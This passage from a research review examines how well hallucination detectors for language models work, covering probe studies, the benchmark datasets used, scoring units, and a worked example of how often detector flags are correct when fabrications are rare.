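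The answers in RAGTruth came from six older models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fed these answers to Llama 3.3, so the hidden states and probabilities they measured reflect how Llama 3.3 processes another model's mistakes. The original model may have been uncertain before it produced an invented detail, but that uncertainty leaves no direct trace in the text.

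Reported successes often come from conditions that suit the detector. Villani and colleagues tested question answering, where an answer usually depends on a single fact. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes detected hallucinations in one model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on one dataset of reading questions. Some of those questions have no answer in the passage, and any specific answer to them counts as a hallucination. A probe could do well on these by detecting that the passage lacks an answer, without detecting anything about the false claim.

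The unit of scoring can also change the result. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, give an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, names or whole sentences. They conclude that scores from different datasets usually can't be compared.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *OpenHalDet* by using the same procedure for 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with four models tested in full. The detectors' ranking changed with the task and the model. Access to hidden states raised the best achievable score but didn't reliably make detectors better. Their result falls between Hussain and Kantarcioglu's bleaker one and the more encouraging individual reports of success. It also fits Obeso and colleagues' finding that supervised probes can do well on the kind of text they were trained for.

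### How many warnings would be right?

AUROC doesn't depend on how common fabrications are, but the share of warnings that are correct does. Suppose 5% of a document's 1,000 claims are fabricated, and a detector catches 80% of the fabrications but wrongly flags 10% of the true claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

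Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are right. For at least half of the flags to be right, the detector could flag no more than about 4% of the true claims.

These figures are close to real ones. On long answers, Obeso and colleagues' best probes caught about 70% of invented details at a false alarm rate of 10%. At those rates, 27% of the flags in this example would be correct. In RAGTruth, 5.6% of words belong to an error. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's sample of HaluBench contains equal numbers of good and bad answers, so a detector's warnings would be correct far more often there than in an ordinary document.

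A detector this weak can still be useful. Someone who checked only the 135 flagged claims would find 40 of the 50 fabrications, and just over 1% of the unflagged claims would be fabricated. A larger share of the flags would be correct where fabrication is more common. In the chatbot citations that Xu and colleagues collected, the share invented ranged from 14% to 95% depending on the model. At the lowest rate, 57% of the detector's flags would be correct, and at the highest, nearly all of them would be.

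### Which fabrications could look implausible?

An implausibility signal could catch a fabrication that conflicts with something the model has learned well. For example, a biography might say that its subject won a prize at the age of 190, or an invented medical study might report that patients stopped breathing for a week and recovered. These claims are implausible on their face, but an invented middle name or page number isn't. In a legal text that Obeso and colleagues reproduce, the model added the fabricated but plausible detail that something happened "at his residence in San Diego".

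*D-Score* (2026) makes a related distinction between unsupported claims that a model could in principle recognise from its internal state and those for which it may lack the necessary information. An implausibility signal can help only with some claims of the first kind. For example, a model may have the information to reject the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, even though the claim isn't absurd.

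Some evidence suggests that worse errors are easier to detect. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested how well three measures of the shape of a model's internal activity detected errors of increasing severity. All three did better as the errors became more severe. For the most severe errors, the best AUROC was 0.92 in mathematics, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting, though the best layer and measure differed between subjects. This agrees with the experiments on implanted facts, in which probes found the absurd falsehoods and missed most of the ordinary ones, although severity isn't quite the same as implausibility.

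Nobody appears to have tested modal difference vectors on fabrications. The nearest experiment is by Hussain and Kantarcioglu. One of their 22 methods builds a vector the way Lepori and colleagues do, but averages the differences between correct and hallucinated answers. It scored a perfect 1.00 on HaluEval and MedHallu, where the prompt contained both answers, and 0.44 on the legal questions. They couldn't use it on HaluBench or RAGTruth because it needs a correct and a hallucinated answer to the same prompt. A vector built in advance from sentences about ovens and freezers would avoid that problem, but it probably wouldn't respond to a fabrication that is possible, such as a house in San Diego.
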